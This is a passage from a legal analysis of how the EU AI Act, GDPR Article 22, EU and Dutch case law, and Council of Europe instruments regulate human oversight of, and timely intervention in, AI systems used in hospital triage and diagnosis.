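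The call-ranking software falls under point 5(d) of Annex III (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), which lists systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, set priorities for sending out ambulances, or triage emergency patients. The point therefore also covers the terminal that gave the woman with the heart attack the lowest priority. By contrast, *The EU AI Act* (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) classifies symptom checkers on a hospital website as limited-risk systems. The same questions about an aching jaw can therefore lead to different duties, depending on whether the provider intends the answers to inform the patient or to decide when she sees a doctor.

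Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that do not materially influence a decision, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task. Software that detects a caller's language and brings in an interpreter might qualify. The Slovenian regulator AKOS points out that the exemption never applies to a system that profiles individuals, and a system that assesses someone's health from personal data is probably doing so. Software that ranks callers is also very unlikely to qualify, because its ranking decides the order in which ambulances are sent.

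Under the draft guidelines, a system that ranks calls does not escape high-risk classification because a dispatcher confirms the ranking. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary, human involvement changes neither a system's purpose nor its area of use, so it does not affect classification. Oversight is a duty that follows from high-risk status, so it cannot also be a way to avoid that status. This is sensible given automation bias. Splitting the software into parts does not avoid the classification either. If one program summarises the call and another turns the summary into a priority, the draft treats them as a single system.

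The chatbot is harder to classify because its provider offers it for almost everything. The European Commission would look at everything the provider says about it, including advertising, contracts and technical documentation. If these materials present the chatbot as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses. Forbidding emergency triage in the terms of service would not exclude that use if the provider's advertisements show a nurse sorting patients with the chatbot.

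The European Commission stresses in its draft on regulated products that the AI Act does not widen the scope of product law. A chatbot that answers a doctor's question about a scan is therefore high-risk under Article 6(1) only if it is a medical device, which depends on what its manufacturer intends it for. A patient whose doctor relies on a general assistant may have less protection under the AI Act than one whose doctor uses a certified scan reader, even if both programs give the same wrong answer.

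### Who is the provider, and who is the deployer?

For the scan reader, the manufacturer is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. For the call-ranking software, the software company is the provider and the ambulance service is the deployer. A hospital that develops its own triage system and puts it into service under its own name is both provider and deployer.

Under Article 25(1), a deployer also becomes a provider if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, if a hospital sets up a chatbot to rank patients on arrival, even though the chatbot's provider clearly excluded triage, the hospital must meet the provider's duties as well as its own. The original provider must normally supply documentation, known failure modes and technical access. Under the amended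 Article 25(2), however, it owes none of this if it had clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The hospital would then have to prove that the model is safe, perhaps without the developer's help.

The rules are less clear when a single doctor asks the same chatbot which of two patients to see first. The exception for personal, non-professional use does not apply, because treating patients is professional work. If the hospital supplies the chatbot, the hospital is the deployer. It is doubtful whether one question changes the system's purpose, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

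### What Article 14 requires of the system

Article 14, the Act's central rule on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* shows that the Omnibus left the article's wording unchanged.

Paragraph 1 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. A screen that shows a ranking but offers no way to change it would not make oversight effective. Under paragraph 2, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The paragraph does not name personality rights, but it covers most of them, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects bodily integrity, private life and personal data.

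Paragraph 3 requires oversight to be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. The provider can build a measure into the system, such as a lock that stops it from lowering a patient's priority without confirmation. The provider can also specify a measure for the deployer to carry out, such as having a nurse look at every patient in the lowest category within ten minutes. Either may be enough, or the provider may combine them.

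Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". For the triage terminal, the five abilities would mean the following:

- (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor its operation. The nurse knows, for instance, that it often underrates heart attacks without chest pain, and can see when it starts to behave oddly.
- (b) Remain aware of automation bias. The nurse knows that a confident display tempts people to stop checking.
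- (c) Interpret the output correctly. The nurse can tell whether "priority 5" means that the system found no danger or that it had too little information.
- (d) Decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output. The nurse can move the woman to the top of the list.
- (e) Intervene in the operation or stop the system so that it comes to rest in a safe state. If the nurse switches it off, the hospital still has a usable list of who is waiting.

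The abilities in (a) to (c) concern what overseers know, and those in (d) and (e) concern what they can do. A stop button is of little use without that knowledge, because the nurse would not know when to press it. The duty in (b) is modest, however, because the system must only enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, and they may still not resist it.

### The two-person rule

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which is identifying people at a distance, typically by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. For example, if data-protection law allows a hospital to use such a camera at its entrance and the camera matches a visitor to someone the hospital has banned, the guard may not turn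 the visitor away because of the match until two people have confirmed it. Recital 73 of the Act allows one of them to be the person operating the system and suggests that automatically logging the two checks may be enough.

The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This large exception covers the areas where a false match can do the most damage, since it may lead to an arrest or a deportation. The European Commission's *Article 26*, which sets out the duties of deployers, still provides some protection. When police search recordings for a suspect's face, they may not make a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based solely on the system's output. They need more than the match, though not necessarily a second person.

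### Whether Article 14 requires prior intervention

Only paragraph 5 of Article 14 requires humans to confirm an output before anyone acts on it. For all other high-risk systems, the article requires that overseers be able to override and stop the system, but does not say they must be able to do so before it affects someone. This difference weighs against a general duty of confirmation, since the legislators wrote a confirmation requirement where they wanted one. The word "reverse" in paragraph 4 also weighs against such a duty, because a person can only reverse something that has already happened.

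But an override that always comes too late is hard to reconcile with the first three paragraphs of Article 14, which require oversight to be effective, aim to prevent or minimise risks, and match the danger. A weekly audit of a triage system would not meet those requirements. The better reading is that Article 14 requires a real chance to veto the output in time when an error can cause serious and irreversible harm, though later reversal may be enough when an error is easy to undo. No court has had to decide this, since the article does not apply yet.

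The prostate system that Shojaei and colleagues describe is a difficult case. It sorts scans into likely cancers, uncertain negatives and confident negatives. Radiologists read the first two groups, but the AI's output is the final diagnosis for the confident negatives. The purpose is to reduce radiologists' workload, and Shojaei and colleagues cite a 12.5 per cent reduction from this kind of filtering. If a radiologist had to confirm every negative, the saving would largely disappear.

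Article 14 does not require that confirmation, but it does require that a radiologist be able to take a particular patient out of the automatic process, for example because a blood test contradicts the scan. The radiologist can do so only if the conflicting result reaches someone, so the provider would have to design an alert or a second check. Prostate cancer usually grows slowly enough that a second reading some days later would still help the patient. Checking a sample of the negative results would protect the patients in the sample, but an error outside it could go unnoticed for years.

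### What the hospital has to do

Article 14 only makes oversight possible. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A hospital would breach this duty if it assigned nobody, as on the Saturday when the woman waited, and probably also if it assigned a nurse who may not change the list without a doctor's permission. Article 26(2) does not specify how many patients one person may watch or whether someone must be on duty whenever the system runs.

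The provider's instructions for use can make prior intervention a legal duty even where Article 14 does not prescribe it. Article 26(1) obliges the hospital to follow those instructions, including the oversight measures they specify for deployers. If the instructions for a triage system require a nurse to confirm every low-priority rating, the hospital may decide how to organise its staff and resources for this check, but it may not omit it. A buyer should therefore read the instructions before signing the contract.

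The hospital must also monitor the system and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that normal use may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority. It must report serious incidents immediately. Suspension comes too late for the patient whose case revealed the fault, but it is an intervention before later patients' rights are infringed. According to Dennstädt and colleagues, fines for breaching the high-risk duties can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

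Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system. According to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, the duty covers public bodies and private entities that provide public services. The European Commission's *Recital 96* mentions healthcare among these services, so a private clinic may have to carry out an assessment. The deployer must describe how it will use the system, whom the system may affect, what could go wrong, how human oversight will work and what will happen if the risks materialise. This assessment is the most useful document in the Act for prior intervention, because a hospital must decide who can stop the system before using it on any patient.

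The assessment is required only for systems that are high-risk under Article 6(2). The ambulance service has to carry one out for its call-ranking software, but a hospital does not need one for a scan reader that is high-risk only as a medical device. Dennstädt and colleagues do not make this distinction clearly enough when they include the assessment in a general compliance plan for clinical AI and apply that plan to a breast cancer imaging system. A hospital may still assess its scan reader voluntarily. The Omnibus has reduced the paperwork by letting deployers refer to, or copy from, the impact assessment they have already made under data-protection law.

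Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to every AI system, including the chatbot. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since July 2026, they have had to take measures to support the development of their staff's AI literacy, without having to guarantee any particular level. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission wanted to abolish the direct duty, but Parliament insisted on keeping it in this softer form. The change matters less for overseers of high-risk systems, because Article 26(2), once it applies, separately requires them to have the necessary competence and training.

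### When the duties begin

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III systems and in August 2027 for regulated products. Standards and national authorities were not ready, and in an EU study that Dennstädt and colleagues cite, only 26 per cent of hospital representatives felt prepared. The Commission proposed to link the start to the availability of standards, but Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates. Parliament approved the text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

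| Tool | High-risk? | Articles 14 and 26 apply from | Article 27 assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan reader, class IIa or higher | Yes, as a medical device | 2 August 2028 | No |
| Emergency-call ranking | Yes, under Annex III | 2 December 2027 | Yes |
| General chatbot that a doctor consults | Depends on how its provider presents it | No date unless it is high-risk | Only if high-risk under Annex III |
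| Chatbot that a hospital sets up to rank emergency patients | Yes, under Annex III | 2 December 2027 | Yes |

A triage system can also be a medical device and fall into both high-risk categories. The amended Article 43(3) requires such a system to undergo the conformity assessment for medical devices, but does not give the starting date. A hospital would be wise to plan for December 2027.

The dates in the table may not apply to older systems. Under the amended Article 111(2), the high-risk rules cover a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If even one unit was on the market before that date, the exception covers the whole model. A private clinic could therefore buy a scan reader in 2029 and have no duties under Article 26, provided the manufacturer first sold that model before August 2028 and has not significantly changed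 its design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. It is uncertain whether this deadline covers every public hospital, since Article 111 uses the term "public authorities" while Article 27 uses the broader term "bodies governed by public law".

Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has banned "nudifier" systems, which create realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Human oversight cannot make such a system lawful. A provider breaks the ban by marketing a system for this purpose, or by marketing one that foreseeably and reproducibly creates such images without significant technical modification and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for this purpose. The Omnibus expressly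 preserves national remedies that protect image, privacy and dignity, so a victim can still seek an injunction under German or Swiss law.

### Medical devices until 2028

The medical technology industry wanted to avoid the double regime by having the AI requirements apply to its products only through the MDR and the parallel regulation on laboratory tests. Parliament supported that approach, but MedTech Europe, evidently disappointed, reports in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that the Council's position prevailed. The machinery industry did get such an arrangement.

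Shojaei and colleagues sorted the duties that apply to a device after its sale into ten groups. Both the AI Act and the MDR require plans for monitoring the device and investigations of serious incidents, but only the MDR requires manufacturers to report trends in less serious ones. The duties on human oversight come almost entirely from the AI Act, though the MDR's software requirements include a partial counterpart.

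This finding matters for rules that the Commission must adopt under the Omnibus by 2 August 2027. The rules will specify where the Act's requirements for regulated products may be limited because product law gives equal or better protection. The Commission may limit Article 14 but not Article 26. If the MDR contains almost nothing on human oversight, the Commission would struggle to justify exempting scan readers from Article 14. A separate proposal from December 2025 could have a greater effect. According to Taylor Wessing, it would make the device regulations the primary framework and apply the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent.

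Until August 2028, the AI Act does not oblige a hospital to appoint an overseer for its scan reader. The hospital must still observe Article 4, the bans in Article 5 and the Act's general transparency rules. The MDR requires the manufacturer to show that the device is safe and performs as intended. The hospital must also comply with data-protection law, including the limits on solely automated decisions in Article 22 of the GDPR, and meet its ordinary duties of care towards patients. A hospital that lets a scan reader issue final diagnoses unsupervised in 2027 may therefore comply with the AI Act and still be liable to a patient whose cancer it missed.

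### Guidelines and standards still to come

Hospitals preparing for these dates have little official guidance on good oversight. The draft guidelines of May 2026 deal only with classification. Their consultation ran until 23 July, and the Commission intends to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy. The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, but the Act sets no deadline for them. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has published a practical guide to human oversight.

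Technical standards will probably have more influence. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, meaning one cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents the first such standard for the AI Act, which concerns quality management and does not cover how to design an override. According to Digital Policy Alert, it has had harmonised status since 14 October 2026.

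The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. DIN, the German standards body, published it on 7 August 2026 and accepted comments until 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). Its table of contents includes reaction times, overload, tests for automation bias, and ways to keep the two reviewers of a biometric match independent of each other. It lists three categories of oversight measure: continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and retrospective review. Another clause covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible.

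The drafters thus accept later review as one form of oversight under Article 14. The conditions they attach to it will matter because a provider who meets them can expect authorities to presume compliance. The text may also become final quickly. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure for AI standards in which a draft that passes the public enquiry can skip the formal vote, and comments from the enquiry then go into the next version. If the oversight standard takes this route, a hospital association that objected in September to the clause on retrospective review would have to wait until the second edition for any change.

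## Establishing what data-protection and human-rights law requires

Hospitals already face legal limits on automation, although the AI Act's oversight duties will begin in December 2027 at the earliest. Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions that software makes about people on its own. Human-rights law protects a patient's wishes whether or not software is involved.

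The GDPR places its duties on the controller, the party that decides why and how to process personal data. In the triage case, the hospital is the controller and also the deployer under the AI Act.

### When software may not decide alone

Article 22(1), reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

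The terminal in the emergency department probably meets all three. The software set the order of the waiting list, and the staff followed it without assessing anyone. Guidelines that the EU's data-protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018 give access to health services as an example of a significant effect.

In most hospitals, the dispute will be about whether a decision is based "solely" on automated processing. Under the same guidelines, human involvement counts only if it is meaningful. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider the relevant data. If a nurse passes on every ranking unread, the decisions are still based solely on automated processing.

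The case is less clear when a doctor could have changed the ranking but never looked at this patient. The better view is that the decision is still solely automated, because the software alone produced the patient's result. If so, Article 22 is stricter than the AI Act in this respect, because a veto that nobody has to consider using may satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act but would not take a decision outside Article 22.

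Lawyers long disagreed about whether a person has to invoke Article 22 for it to apply. *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* (Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler, 2022) sets out the arguments for reading it as a prohibition and for reading it as a right. The wording favours a right, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission presents it as one in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*. On that reading, a hospital could automate its decisions until somebody objected, which would not help patients unaware of the software. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice decided that Article 22(1) is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

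### The exceptions and the stricter rule for health data

Article 22(2) permits solely automated decisions when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them and provides suitable safeguards, or when the person has given explicit consent.

Article 22(4) narrows these exceptions for sensitive data, including health data. The decision may use such data only if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law permits the processing for reasons of substantial public interest. In both cases the controller must also have suitable safeguards in place.

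Article 9 of the GDPR contains a longer list of grounds for using health data, including medical care and protecting the life of someone who cannot consent. Those grounds allow the hospital to open the woman's electronic record and use it to treat her. Because they do not appear in Article 22(4), the hospital cannot rely on them to leave a significant decision about her to software, a limit that hospitals can easily overlook.

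A private clinic therefore cannot rely on the contract exception, even if it can show that automated triage is necessary to perform its treatment contract. Consent is possible but difficult, because it must be freely given, and a frightened patient who must use the terminal to get onto the waiting list has no real choice. A hospital could let patients see a nurse instead, without a longer wait. An unconscious patient cannot consent. The remaining exception is legislation, so a hospital that wants to run unattended triage should be able to name the statute that permits it.

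Without valid consent or such a statute, a person must assess the patient before the ranking determines when she sees a doctor. For health data, Article 22 therefore already requires, in effect, that a person intervene beforehand, although its text never mentions timing.

### Human intervention after the decision

The best-known safeguard in Article 22 of the GDPR applies when a controller relies on a contract or consent to make a solely automated decision. Article 22(3) then requires suitable measures to protect the person, including at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express a point of view and to contest the decision.

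The GDPR's right to human intervention can apply after a decision has taken effect, because people can contest only a decision that already exists and must request the intervention. Recital 71, which explains the provision, likewise mentions an explanation of the decision "reached after such assessment". Article 12(3) gives the controller up to a month to tell the person what it has done about a request, with a possible two-month extension if requests are complex or numerous. A patient having a heart attack cannot wait that long, although a bank customer who wants a refused loan reviewed usually can.

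Article 22(3) of the GDPR requires "suitable" measures to safeguard people's rights, which could be read to require the controller to provide human intervention in time to prevent harm. If a decision can cause irreversible harm within an hour, a review a month later hardly safeguards anyone's rights. This argument is sound, but it depends on interpretation, and a hospital should not rely on patients to make it. If a statute authorises the automated decision, Article 22(3) does not apply and the statute itself must contain the safeguards.

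Swiss law relies more openly on later review. Under Article 21 of the Federal Act on Data Protection, whose revised version has been in force since September 2023, a controller must inform people about a solely automated decision that has legal consequences for them or affects them considerably. They may then give their view and ask for a natural person to review the decision. These duties do not apply if the person has expressly consented to an automated decision, or if the decision concerns a contract and grants what the person asked for. Swiss data-protection law has no general ban like the one in Article 22(1) of the GDPR, so a Swiss patient who needs protection before harm occurs has to rely on the rules about consent, personality rights and medical care.

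### When a score is already the decision

The judgment in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023, settled the dispute about prohibition. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving a poor score. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had reached the score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

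The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. Otherwise there would be a gap in protection, because the lender does not know how the score was calculated and cannot explain it, while SCHUFA, which does know, would not have to explain it because it had made no decision.

The ruling concerns credit scores passed from one company to another, but its reasoning can apply more widely. If an outside company calculates triage scores and the hospital's nurses adopt them almost without exception, the company could be making the decision, even though a nurse confirms every entry. The position is less certain within a single organisation, because the gap that worried the Court does not arise in the same form.

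The Court did not define "draws strongly". A high rate of agreement does not prove that nurses draw strongly on the score, since nurses who assess every patient carefully will also often agree with an accurate system. A hospital would do better to record what the nurse examined and whether she reached her own view before she saw the score. If she took a pulse, asked about the pain and then agreed, the score was only one of several facts she considered.

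*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, concerns what a person can find out after an automated decision. A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her creditworthiness automatically and found it insufficient. The Austrian authorities ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment, but the customer could not get the order enforced, and a Vienna court referred the case to the Court of Justice.

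The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough, but it might suffice to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the agency considers some of the information a trade secret, it must submit that information to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

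In triage, such an explanation might show that entering chest pain instead of jaw pain would have put the woman in the second-highest category. That would help her contest the ranking or claim damages. It might also alert the hospital to a dangerous fault in its software, but it would not undo the ninety-minute delay.

### When a human review is only symbolic

In rulings of 4 April 2023 on the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined what counts as real human involvement. Uber had blocked several drivers' accounts because its systems had detected signs of fraud. The drivers wanted to know how these decisions were made. Uber replied that Article 22 did not apply because members of its risk team had reviewed the cases, and the lower court had accepted this.

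The appeal court found that Uber had failed to show that its employees' part in the decisions was much more than symbolic. Uber had not adequately explained what the employees had assessed or what qualified them to do so, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before blocking them. The court ordered Uber to give the drivers information about the logic behind the decisions. In the parallel Ola case, it required Ola to explain how it used automated processing, including a score for the probability of fraud.

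The Dutch appeal court's rulings do not bind courts in other countries, and they concern drivers' livelihoods, not patients' health. Their most useful point is that the company, having claimed that humans were involved, had to show what those humans did. A hospital that wants to rely on its nurses' involvement should expect to have to do the same. A log that records only the time of each click would be weak evidence, especially if it shows a nurse confirming forty priorities in one minute.

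### How the Digital Omnibus would change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. The proposal came in the same package as the AI Act amendments that took effect in July 2026, but the two were split into separate laws, and the data-protection part is still under negotiation.

The Commission wants to replace the right "not to be subject to" an automated decision with a list of conditions under which such a decision is allowed. It would also widen the contract exception. At present, a controller must show that the automated decision is necessary for the contract, which is difficult if an employee could make the same decision. Under the proposal, the fact that a human could decide would no longer prevent the controller from using software alone.

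AK Europa, the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objects in *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026) that the Commission is turning away from the general ban on automated decisions. The digital-rights network EDRi (2026) warns that such decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, and that human intervention could become a formality. The Amsterdam rulings give this concern some support, since Uber described its human involvement as real even under the present, stricter wording.

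The member states, negotiating in the Council of the EU, have proposed reversing some of the Commission's changes. An explanatory note from April, Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a compromise that keeps the prohibition, the limited exceptions and the character of Article 22 as a right. The compromise still accepts the Commission's point about contracts and places it in a recital. A draft negotiating mandate of 22 June, Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), contains the same clarification.

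The change would affect hospitals less than the dispute suggests, because the Commission's proposal would keep the separate rule on sensitive data. A clinic would still need explicit consent or a suitable law before letting software make decisions based on health data. The wider contract exception would affect lenders, online platforms and employers more.

The member states took longer than planned to agree. The Council took the item off its agenda in late June after Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a page by the Czech trade association AAVIT. The Council announced its position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The wording may have changed since June, so the earlier drafts are only a guide to what the Council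 will defend on Article 22.

Negotiations between the institutions cannot start until Parliament has its own position, as White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Rudl expects that position in February 2027. A joint draft report by two parliamentary committees, published in June, largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions proposed in an earlier civil-liberties draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). But EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break* notes that the draft does not yet cover every issue, because the political groups partly disagree.

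Opposition also continues outside the institutions. On 19 November a coalition of civil-society groups, trade unions, researchers and companies urged legislators not to sacrifice citizens' rights for the sake of simplification. The French human-rights league (LDH), one of the signatories, published the appeal as *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026). For now, Article 22 applies in its original wording, and a hospital that plans around the Commission's version would be breaking the law.

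### Air-passenger data: review before the measure

The clearest EU rule requiring a human to act first applies to the screening of air passengers. Airlines send authorities their passengers' booking data, such as names, itineraries, luggage and payment details. Software compares the data with police databases and with criteria meant to indicate terrorism or serious crime. A match can lead to questioning, a search or an arrest.

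In *Opinion 1/15* of 26 July 2017, requested by the European Parliament, the Court of Justice found that a planned agreement on sending passenger data to Canada was incompatible with EU law in the form proposed. Because automated analysis of unverified data inevitably produces errors, the Court required an individual re-examination of every positive result by non-automated means before the authorities took any measure against the passenger.

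*Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), decided on 21 June 2022, applied similar reasoning within the EU. A Belgian human-rights organisation had challenged the Belgian law that implemented the EU's directive on passenger data. The Court let the directive stand but interpreted it narrowly. The procedure now has to work as follows:

1. The software reports a match to the national passenger information unit.
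2. An employee of the unit reviews the match individually, using objective criteria that the state has laid down.
3. The unit passes the result to the police or another competent authority only if the review supports the suspicion.
4. That authority may not take a decision that significantly harms the passenger on the basis of the automated match alone.

The unit must also document its review so that it can check its own work and others can examine whether the processing was lawful. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the authorities should, where appropriate, prefer the reviewer's result. The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that could change the assessment criteria or their weight without human intervention. Such a system might leave nobody able to explain a match, so the passenger could not challenge it effectively.

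According to the judgment, at least five out of six people whom the automated processing identified in 2018 and 2019 turned out, on individual review, to be false matches. The reviewers did more than confirm the automated results, since they cleared people who would otherwise have faced unfounded suspicion.

The rule binds authorities that handle passenger data, and no court has extended it to hospitals. The Court derived it from the rights to private life, data protection and non-discrimination in the EU's Charter, which also protect patients. But the case concerned the mass screening of people under no suspicion, and a patient seeking hospital care is in a different position.

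A hospital would also face a practical obstacle in copying the procedure. Passenger review covers positive matches because false matches harm travellers, but the woman with the aching jaw was harmed because the software did not flag her. A hospital that reviewed only urgent cases would check patients who were already about to see a doctor and overlook her. To provide the same protection, it would have to review the low-priority cases, which are far more numerous.

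### Checks before publication that software may carry out

EU law can also require a check before harm occurs without requiring a human to make it. *Russmedia* (C-492/23), decided on 2 December 2025, concerned a Romanian classified advertising website. In August 2018 an unknown person posted an advertisement there that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The site's operator removed it less than an hour after she complained, but other websites had already copied it.

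The Court of Justice held that the operator was a controller for the personal data in the advertisements. Before publication, it must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data and check whether the advertiser is the person the data is about. If not, it must refuse to publish unless the advertiser can show that this person explicitly consented or that another exception applies. The operator must also take security measures against such advertisements being copied to other sites. It cannot avoid these duties by relying on the liability exemption for companies that merely host other people's content.

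Russmedia reviewed the advertisement very quickly after publication, but still too late. The case supports the argument that irreversible infringements require action beforehand, but not that a human must take it, because the operator may use appropriate technical and organisational measures. For example, a filter can hold back a suspicious advertisement, and an automated identity check can establish who placed it.

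The difference from passenger data is understandable, because a wrong match at an airport can deprive someone of their liberty, while wrongly holding back an advertisement only delays it. The judgment concerns online marketplaces and sensitive data, so it does not settle what every platform must do with every photograph. For a hospital, its reasoning is most relevant to disclosures. If an AI system sends discharge letters, an automatic check of the recipient's address before sending may protect confidentiality better than a check by a tired employee.

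### Establishing a patient's wishes before treatment

Human-rights law considers the timing of intervention from the patient's perspective. *Pindo Mulla v. Spain*, decided by the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights on 17 September 2024, concerned a Jehovah's Witness who refused blood transfusions for religious reasons. She recorded her refusal in an official advance directive in 2017 and refused a transfusion again in writing in June 2018, when she went to a hospital in Soria with serious internal bleeding.

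The next day an ambulance took her to a hospital in Madrid that could offer treatment without blood. Before she arrived, doctors there contacted the duty judge and wrongly reported that she had verbally refused all treatment, when she had refused only blood. The judge consulted a forensic doctor and a prosecutor and authorised whatever treatment was needed to save her life. She was conscious on arrival, but nobody told her about the order or asked for her consent. She learned after the operation that she had received transfusions.

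The Court unanimously found a violation of Article 8 of the Convention, read in the light of the freedom of religion in Article 9. It held that doctors who have reason to doubt a patient's refusal of life-saving treatment must make reasonable efforts to establish what the patient wants. If they still cannot establish it sufficiently, the duty to protect life prevails. In this case the judge had relied on incomplete and incorrect information, and nobody had properly examined whether the patient could still decide for herself.

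Four professionals with different roles took part before the operation, but they still infringed her rights because they relied on one wrong sentence about her wishes, which no one checked with her. Hospitals that let AI summarise records for emergency doctors face the same danger. If a summary turns "refuses blood products" into "refuses treatment", a doctor who relies on it to approve the next step does not protect the patient. Someone has to check the original document or, if the patient is awake, ask them.

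The judgment concerns the refusal of treatment and requires states to provide a sound decision-making process. It gives oversight before treatment a purpose, which is to ensure that a competent patient's own will has priority over the staff's judgment or a machine's recommendation. It contains no general rule that a human must approve an AI system's output.

Article 5 of the Oviedo Convention, a 1997 Council of Europe treaty on human rights and biomedicine, allows an intervention in the health field only after the person has given free and informed consent. The person must receive appropriate information beforehand and may withdraw consent at any time. If a patient can no longer express their wishes, Article 9 requires doctors to take account of those they expressed earlier. When consent cannot be obtained because of an emergency, Article 8 permits medically necessary interventions for the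 patient's benefit.

These articles apply to AI even though they do not mention it. Adjusting a patient's medication requires the same consent whether software or a doctor does it. One consent can cover a series of adjustments, as with an insulin pump whose automatic operation the patient has understood and accepted. That consent would not cover a new kind of treatment that the software later selected by itself.

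Spain and Switzerland are parties to the Oviedo Convention, but Germany has never signed it. A German patient has similar protection under the Civil Code's rules on consent and Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which Germany has ratified.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence deals with AI directly but gives less detail on when a human must act. The Council of Europe (2024) opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. It binds the states and organisations that ratify it to adopt or maintain suitable measures in their own law, so a patient could not sue a clinic for breaching the Convention.

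Several articles of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence are relevant to human intervention before an infringement. Article 7 requires states to adopt measures to respect human dignity and individual autonomy. Article 8 requires adequate transparency and oversight, tailored to the context and the risks. Neither prescribes a form of oversight, so a state could meet them with a duty to confirm outputs, a right of veto or a supervisory authority, depending on the system.

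Article 14 covers remedies for human-rights violations. People affected by a system that may significantly affect human rights must be able to get enough information to contest decisions that the system made or substantially informed. Where appropriate, they must also be able to contest the use of the system itself. They need an effective way to complain to a competent authority. These remedies mainly help after a decision, though a successful challenge to a system's use would protect later patients.

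Article 15, the most relevant article, requires effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights under the applicable law for people affected by an AI system that significantly affects the enjoyment of human rights. The official explanatory report gives human oversight as an example, including human review before or after a decision is made, and says that overseers should, where appropriate, have the necessary competence, training and authority. The drafters thus considered both kinds of review and left the choice to the states.

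As with Article 14 of the AI Act, the word "effective" may still mean that later review alone is not enough for automated triage. The Strasbourg court developed its rules on suspensive effect from the same word, but the AI convention has no court of its own to develop such rules.

The convention also lets states choose between applying its principles and obligations directly to private companies and taking other appropriate measures. The declarations collected in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* show that Norway chose direct application and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU declared that it will apply the convention to private actors by implementing the AI Act. A private clinic in the EU is therefore unlikely to face a separate set of oversight duties from the convention.

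### Whether the AI convention is in force

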